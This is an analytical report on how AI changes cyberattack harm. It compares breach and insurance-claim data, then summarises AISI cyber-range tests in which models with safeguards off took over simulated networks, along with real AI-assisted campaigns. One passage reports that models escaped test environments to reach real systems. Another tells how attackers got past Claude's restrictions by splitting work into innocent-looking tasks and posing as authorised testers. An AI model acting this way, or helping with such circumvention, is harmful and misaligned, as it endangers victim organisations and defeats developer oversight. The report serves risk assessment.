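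### Responders and insurers see different victims

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, carried out in 2025. Exploits were the most common way attackers got in for the sixth year running, so they overtook passwords among Mandiant's clients long before they did in Verizon's data. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found the opposite order in its own 2025 cases. Accounts without multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity besides the password, came first by a wide margin.

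Insurers' figures come from claims. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports 2025 data from Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Claims Journal's *Report Mulls How Most Ransomware Incidents Start* (2025) reports Coalition's figures from a year earlier.

| Sample | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with credentials |
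|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches to October 2025 | 31% | 13% |
| Mandiant, all 2025 cases | 32% | 9% |
| Mandiant, 2025 ransomware cases | 27% | 10%, plus 20% by automated password guessing |
| Rapid7, 2025 cases | 25% | 44% |
| Coalition, 2025 ransomware claims | 38% | 27% |
| Coalition, ransomware claims a year earlier | 29% | 47% |

The exploit share is fairly stable across the samples, between a quarter and two-fifths. The credential share varies much more, partly because each organisation distinguishes stolen passwords, guessed passwords and phishing differently. Mandiant also has a separate category for break-ins that used another group's earlier access, and these began 30% of its ransomware cases. Some of that earlier access must have come through passwords or software flaws.

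Each sample has its own bias. Mandiant's clients are organisations that hire a leading investigator, and their attackers include many spies. Rapid7's customers may have had more accounts without MFA. Insurers hear about many small incidents that no investigator would see, but only from companies that bought insurance. They also ask about security before selling a policy, so the worst-defended companies may be missing. Still, the shift in Coalition's claims supports Verizon's finding, because it is in the same direction and doesn't depend on Verizon's new sources.

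These samples also leave out some of the easiest flaws. Mandiant's exploit count, like the KEV catalogue, excludes flaws without a CVE identifier, and Mandiant lists SQL injection separately among the less common ways in. In cloud break-ins, exploits accounted for only 6% of cases, compared with 23% for phone-based deception. Some categories do not show the cause. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that, among the insurer At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry point, 73% began at a VPN, the gateway through which staff connect from outside. An attacker can get through a VPN with a memory-corruption exploit or with an employee's password.

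The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 cases were an authorisation flaw in SAP NetWeaver, an authentication flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite and an unsafe deserialization flaw in Microsoft SharePoint. None was a memory corruption flaw. But attackers exploited all three as zero-days, so somebody had to find them first, which can be the hard part with this kind of flaw. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch was public, and six more did so afterwards.

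### What an attack costs

Insurers measure how often claims occur separately from how much they cost. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per policy, which the last column of this table shows for Coalition's 2025 figures.

| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policies | Average loss | Expected loss per policy |
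|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47 | $27,000 | $127 |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42 | $141,000 | $592 |
| Ransomware | 0.32 | $262,000 | $838 |

Email compromise is the most common claim but contributes the least to losses. Ransomware claims are a third less frequent but contribute $838, more than six times as much. Exploits began 38% of the ransomware cases. If the loss didn't depend on how the attacker got in, exploits would account for about $318 of the $838 and credentials for about $226. This gives a rough loss figure for software flaws as a group, but there is no way to divide the $318 between injection and memory corruption.

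The average loss can also be far from the typical one. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed about 70,000 US insurance claims from 2019 to October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, the median was $83,000, but a tenth exceeded $920,000 and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Verizon chose not to publish the average but says it has seven digits, which makes it at least 12 times the median. A small number of very large losses must therefore account for most of the money.

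Software supply chain claims are an extreme example. They make up about 2% of all claims, but the largest 2.5% of them, around 15 claims, exceeded $100 million each. Those claims alone add roughly $50,000 to the average loss across all claims. Some of them may not involve an attacker, because Verizon includes faulty updates that caused outages in this category. The true losses were probably higher, since insurers stop paying at the policy limit and the study leaves out uninsured losses and damage to reputation.

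Estimates of severity therefore vary a good deal. At-Bay's average ransomware loss was $508,000, almost twice Coalition's. Severity may also depend more on where a flaw is than on its class. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* found that 21% of attacks that began with an exploit or a password started at a firewall, and that these attacks were unusually expensive because a firewall often gives access to the rest of the business. Sophos sells firewalls, but its explanation makes sense for any class of flaw.

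### Five attacks

Well-documented attacks fill some of the gaps in the claims data. The UK's National Audit Office and health department published the figures for WannaCry, and the US Justice Department published those for NotPetya. For MOVEit, the security company Emsisoft counted the victims from public disclosures, and the loss figure comes from one victim, the government contractor Maximus, which reported it to investors. The US health department counted the people affected by the Change Healthcare attack, and Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, reported the cost. The SharePoint details come from Mandiant.

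| Attack | How it worked | Victims | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Memory corruption in Windows file sharing, with automatic spread | More than 200,000 computers; about a third of England's NHS trusts | £92 million for the NHS in England |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | A tampered software update, then the same Windows flaw and stolen passwords | Companies and public bodies in many countries | Nearly $1 billion for three victims |
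| MOVEit, May 2023 | SQL injection in a file-transfer product | More than 2,700 organisations and about 95 million people | About $15 million initially for Maximus |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | A stolen password on a remote-access portal without MFA | About 193 million people | About $3.1 billion in 2024 |
| SharePoint, July 2025 | Unsafe deserialization, sometimes chained with path traversal | Widespread, with no total | No total |

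The loss at Change Healthcare is the largest in the table, and the attackers got in without exploiting a software flaw. The loss was so large because hospitals, pharmacies and insurers across the United States used the company to process payments, and many of them had no quick replacement when its systems went offline.

MOVEit is the best evidence that an injection flaw can cause harm on a huge scale. The criminal group CL0P found the flaw before it was fixed and stole files directly from servers built to hold other people's data. It didn't have to move through each victim's network or encrypt anything, so one exploit and a list of exposed servers were most of what it needed. The average harm per organisation was probably far below Change Healthcare's, but the attack affected thousands of organisations.

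The two 2017 attacks are the closest thing to a natural experiment in which a hard exploit suddenly becomes public. Writing a reliable exploit for the Windows flaw took great skill, but an anonymous group published one in April 2017. Microsoft's president said the code had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry used the published exploit within a month and NotPetya used it about six weeks after that, so neither attacker had to develop it.

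Memory corruption does not explain all of this harm, though. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so WannaCry mostly hit computers that nobody had updated. NotPetya got into its first victims through an update to Ukrainian tax software and used stolen passwords to reach computers that did have the fix. The attacks were so damaging because they spread without a person directing them. An injection or authentication flaw can also allow this if the exploit works without a login and one infected machine can reach the next.

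In the SharePoint case, attackers used the same flaw for different purposes. At least two groups exploited it as a zero-day, and three more did so after the July patches. Most, including a group that Mandiant suspects of spying for China, explored the network and secured their access, but one criminal group installed ransomware. Severity depended on who used the exploit, which no ranking of flaws by difficulty could have predicted.

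### From expected harm to added harm

The expected annual harm from a vulnerability class is the number of incidents, *N*, multiplied by the average loss, *L*. A defender can use this to see which class is costing the most today. The effect of AI is the change in that product, *N′L′* − *NL*, where *N′* and *L′* are the values after AI makes the class easier to exploit. If the average loss stays the same, the added harm is *L* × (*N′* − *N*).

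AI may add little to a class with a high *NL*, because cheaper or faster exploits matter only to the extent that attackers were already spending money or time on exploits. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that AI cuts the cost of an exploit by 90%. It also assumes that the number of incidents is inversely proportional to the attacker's total cost, so halving that cost doubles the number of incidents.

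| Invented example | Missing login checks | Memory flaws in network equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average loss | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $20 million |
| Attacker's cost per incident | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Part of that cost spent on the exploit | $500 | $40,000 |
| Cost per incident with AI | $9,550 | $14,000 |
| Incidents with AI | 1,047 | 179 |
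| Added harm | $4.7 million | $51 million |

Before AI is factored in, missing login checks cause five times as much harm as memory flaws, and they still cause more afterwards. But AI adds about 11 times as much harm through attacks on memory flaws as through missing login checks, because the exploit accounted for most of the cost of those attacks.

The result reverses if AI writes exploits and also halves the attacker's other costs, such as choosing victims, moving through their networks and negotiating the ransom. An attack through a missing login check (the easy class) then costs $4,800, and one through a memory flaw (the hard class) costs $9,000. Incidents rise to about 2,083 for the easy class and 278 for the hard class, adding $108 million and $91 million in harm, respectively.

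The $51 million estimate may be too high for two reasons. First, some of the attackers who take up the cheaper memory exploits would otherwise have broken in with a password. If three-quarters of the extra incidents would have happened anyway, with the same losses, the added loss would fall to about $13 million. Second, the extra victims may be smaller than the existing ones, because cheaper attacks make smaller companies worth attacking. In Verizon's claims, the median loss was $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million, compared with $283,000 for those above $250 million. Applying the current average loss to the extra victims could therefore overstate the added harm considerably, though a small company may find its loss harder to survive.

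### Are attackers short of exploits or of labour?

One reason to expect little extra harm from AI that can exploit easy flaws is that attackers can already exploit them with little effort. Verizon looked at 991 KEV flaws with recent exploitation activity and found that nearly half were under attack on an average of 96% of days. About 80% of that half had CVE records from before 2024, so working exploits had probably been around for years. Attackers also have plenty of targets, since Verizon estimates that 47 million of the cases in its 2025 scanning records, 9% of the total, will stay unpatched for the foreseeable future. An attacker who already has a working exploit and a scanner to find unpatched systems therefore gains little from a model that can write the same exploit.

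This argument works best for known flaws in common products. It is weaker for unknown ones, such as the SAP and Oracle zero-days, where a model could find the flaw for an attacker. It doesn't apply to flaws in companies' own software, because each has to be found separately and almost none of these records include them.

The opposing argument is that attacks take skilled work even when the exploit is easy. Someone still has to decide which of thousands of vulnerable servers are worth attacking, find the valuable data and avoid detection. If attackers have more vulnerable servers than skilled people to work on them, a model that does this work would increase harm most through the easy vulnerability classes, because those expose the most servers.

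Some of Mandiant's findings fit this view. In its SAP cases, attackers secured their access and explored the network but went no further. They might have lacked the people to continue, but they may also have been spies who wanted nothing more at that stage, or investigators may have stopped them. Ransomware groups also increasingly rely on access that others have obtained, which was the starting point for 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. This specialisation suggests that breaking in and profiting from a break-in take different skills. It also means that criminals already have a market that eases the shortage, which leaves less for AI to improve.

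Verizon has some evidence that attackers' capacity for exploitation is also limited. It followed about 1,000 flaws over six years and found that the chance of renewed attacks roughly halves once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, and halves again at 90 days. Verizon connects this to the number of exploits and scanning systems that attackers can maintain at once, and warns that AI could remove the limit. This is only weak support for the labour argument, because the same pattern could appear if defenders patch the remaining machines or attackers find something better.

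The frequency of insurance claims should eventually distinguish between the two views better than any of this evidence. Help Net Security reports that Coalition's ransomware claims stayed flat in 2025, at 0.32 per 100 policies.

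## Complete attacks carried out by AI, simulated and real

An exploit is only one part of an attack, and AI models now also do much of the rest, such as stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The strongest models of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network without human help, while criminals and spies use AI to run ordinary attacks faster. In both settings, the class of flaw seems to limit an attack only when there is no easier way in.

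### How a cyber range works

Most of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber ranges are simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines and vulnerabilities into a chain. What a model gains at one step, such as a password or control of another machine, lets it attempt the next. The model receives a goal and a starting position, and must choose its own commands and recover from its own mistakes.

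Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps across four sub-networks, once in ten attempts. AISI notes that this range, like others of its kind, has no defences. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, has stronger defences and no planted route.

| Range | Route | Defences | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 planted steps | None | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
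| | | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | | | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Planted | None | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | None planted | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Success on isolated tasks overstated how reliably the earlier models could finish a whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on six isolated tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process. But Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in only six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in only three of ten.

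Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, *p*, a model would complete the attack with probability *p*³². A 60% completion rate would then require *p* to be about 98.4%, a 30% rate would require 96.3%, and Kimi K3's 10% would require 93.1%. A gap of about five percentage points per step would therefore produce a sixfold difference in completion rates. These per-step rates are illustrative, not measured, since steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry.

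A hard flaw can matter much more than this if the route depends on it. Suppose an attack has 31 routine steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one browser exploit with a 20% chance. A model would complete about 11% of these attacks. If it could replace the browser exploit with three more routine steps, it would complete about 50%. Getting better at browser exploits would then hardly help it. The designers of a range with a planted route decide whether such a detour exists, so the results show how well a model follows a long chain, but not which classes of flaw an attacker would need elsewhere.

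### The range with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network's Windows machines belong to three groups, for corporate, management and research work, each with its own accounts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The model started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password.

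AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even that would be high for a network that AISI had expected to stay challenging for some time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

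The models had to do original research to get in. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

These skills, and the fact that the goal was a login secret, suggest that the models mainly had to work out how the machines grant access, rather than how to corrupt memory. If so, a ranking by vulnerability class would put many of the decisive weaknesses near the bottom, alongside missing login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the range, though AISI thinks it might have with more time or different prompts. Difficulty clearly mattered, but it came from how well the designers had secured the network.

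Other tests recorded a less abrupt improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular scored Sol at 27% and GPT-6 Astra at 59% on a set of end-to-end attack scenarios, whereas Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. A range that counts only complete attacks can hide progress until a model is reliable enough to finish, which makes the improvement look sudden. GPT-6 Astra also completed Zero Energy despite solving none of the Elite challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, so a model can take over a network without being able to beat the hardest individual targets.

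### What the ranges leave out

A configuration mistake in Zero Energy let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold, which The Last Ones provides by design. So neither range tests whether a model can break in from outside. Exploited flaws were the way in for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study. A model might be excellent at moving through a network and still need a particular class of flaw to enter it. AISI plans to test entry and movement separately in the next version.

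Some other features made Zero Energy easier than a real network with the same design. The goal was to recover a login secret, and AISI had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects such secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so it offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do. It isn't clear whether these differences made the test easier or harder overall.

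The lack of a security team is probably the most important omission. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks by CISA's human testers on two real organisations. The testers got into both. Staff at the water facility quickly isolated the intrusion and stopped it from going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy has automated protection but nobody responding, so it is more like the government organisation. Two cases are too few to show how often defenders succeed, but at the water facility the response mattered more than whatever flaw had let the testers in.

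More models are also becoming able to finish simulated attacks. In The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Sanabria reports that Booz Allen gave each model an attacking machine and no supporting software, and at first only Claude Mythos took full control of the test's Windows network. Less than a week later, GPT-6 Astra also did so reliably, and three other models, including the open model GLM-5.2, did so occasionally. Sanabria adds that Booz Allen expected every model to master both halves of its test within six months.

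### From test networks to real victims

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from several leading developers also got out of their test environments and reached real systems. People had begun deliberately misusing AI in complete attacks before then.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got around the model's restrictions by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, including scanning for weaknesses, writing exploit code, collecting passwords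 and sorting stolen data. People stepped in for a few important decisions.

The attackers got into only a small number of the targets. They relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Anthropic gave few details of the flaws, so the case is weak evidence about vulnerability classes. It is better evidence that AI can reduce the labour an attack requires. Claude handled most of the routine steps, which let a small team work on many organisations at once, although people had to check its results for mistakes.

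By late 2026 similar automation no longer depended on one company's product. Artex is an open-source program that can turn any language model into a hacking agent. Its developer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states use it. According to the FBI, some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so some real networks seem much easier to take over than AISI's hardened one.

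Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces part of the alert, describes two campaigns. In South Korea, attackers seeking money took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected customer environments. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, emphasises that Artex attacks often use trust an organisation has already granted. An attacker who can sign in through a supplier's access may not need a software flaw in the final victim's systems.

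Artex also reportedly featured in an attack on the European Commission. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel services for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it. It knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly. The Commission caused part of the disruption itself by taking services offline as a precaution, so an attack can be disruptive even if the attacker steals little.

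It is hard to tell how many people use Artex for crime. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that researchers had found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels by 24 November, about 90% of them first seen after the developer removed the program. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. According to the FBI's December notice, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks.

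The NCSC has been more specific about the weaknesses involved. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned about Artex and similar tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel". The agency's examples of what AI can find in minutes are a forgotten access key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. The unprotected API is a missing login check, the standard example of an easy flaw. The forgotten key would normally have no CVE number, so it would not appear in the KEV catalogue.

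This is consistent with Semgrep's finding that models miss most permission flaws, because Semgrep tested whether one user could reach another's data. An API with no login check is easier to notice from outside, since it responds to requests from people who haven't logged in. An attacker also needs only one way in, so a model that misses most of a company's flaws can still break into it.

### What attackers ask AI to do

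Verizon's 2026 study includes an analysis, done with Anthropic, of people who misused Claude. The two companies classified these people's requests using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups specific methods, called techniques, under broader aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

Attackers typically sought help with about 15 techniques, and some with as many as 50. Most of these techniques were familiar. Verizon described AI's main effect as "currently operational", meaning that AI automated and expanded methods defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon also warned that this assessment might already be out of date, and the study's data did not cover Mythos (CGTN, 2026).

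The study found that under 2.5% of observations involved uncommon methods, but accounts of it differ on which observations this covers. TechTarget applies the figure to all AI-assisted actions. theCUBE Research applies it to malware development and explains that the less common techniques are those with few published malware examples. The narrower reading is more likely to be right because it explains how the analysts decided what was uncommon. On that reading, attackers mostly asked for kinds of malware that already existed, and the figure doesn't measure how difficult the flaws they exploited were.

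Even complete access to the data might not show whether AI users preferred the easy vulnerability classes, because ATT&CK describes what an attacker does with an exploit rather than the mistake that made it possible. An SQL injection in a website and a buffer overflow in a firewall can both count as exploiting a public-facing application. A kernel exploit would usually count as privilege escalation, as would the abuse of a much simpler flaw that gave the attacker the same control. The study could answer the question only if someone added a CWE number to each case.

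The study does show that exploits were only part of what attackers wanted help with. theCUBE Research reports that phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. Phishing began only 16% of the cases in Verizon's breach records. The percentages measure different things, but the gap makes sense because models could write convincing messages long before they could exploit a browser.

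Anthropic later published a longer version of the analysis, covering 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, these users had applied AI to all 14 of ATT&CK's broad aims. Anthropic concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. In the more novel cases, according to Verizon as quoted in the National Law Review, attackers chained several stages together or let an agent make decisions about targets. These cases were novel because of how much of the operation the AI ran, though each stage could still use an old method.

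Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, also question whether an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, is a good guide to how dangerous they are. AI can supply both to an attacker who lacks them. Difficulty tiers have the same problem, since a rare skill no longer identifies the most dangerous attackers once a model can provide it to anyone with access.

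Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to map their methods, so the sample probably favours attackers who used Claude heavily or made little effort to hide their purpose. An attacker who asked for help with one piece of code would be harder to recognise. Anthropic also can't see what people do with other companies' models, or with open models on their own computers. Artex works with any model, so the accounts that one company bans may represent a shrinking share of attackers.

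### Have attackers needed new flaws?

Sanabria argued in September 2026 that old flaws serve criminals well enough. Part of the argument was a prediction that criminals would adopt AI quickly once it could carry out an entire attack. Attackers were already using AI for phishing, copying websites and parts of their operations, but Sanabria had seen little evidence that they regularly used it to create zero-days. Cost might delay adoption until open models could complete attacks reliably.

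The prediction held up within about ten weeks, when the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the rise partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The attackers were still using familiar weaknesses, as Sanabria expected. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in September, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost $168. But AISI had that model without its safeguards, and an ordinary criminal would have to get around the safeguards or use a weaker model.

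Sanabria's other claim, that zero-day use has not risen, is harder to check. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, officials had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. This supports Sanabria's view that finding more flaws doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. However, total exploitation is a poor measure of zero-day use, because if zero-days accounted for 5% of attacks, doubling the number of zero-day attacks would raise the total by only 5%.

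CISA added about twice as many flaws to the KEV catalogue from August to late November as in the same months of 2025, which gives a different impression. Some were zero-days, such as the one in Metabase, but many could be N-days. A fair test of Sanabria's claim would count only the flaws that attackers used before the fix, and would have to wait for investigators to discover the quieter cases.

Those quieter cases may involve the hardest flaws. The NCSC finds current AI tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that this could change if developers design them for stealth. A criminal who uses Artex against hundreds of companies is likely to appear in somebody's records, but a spy who runs an open model privately against a few people may not.
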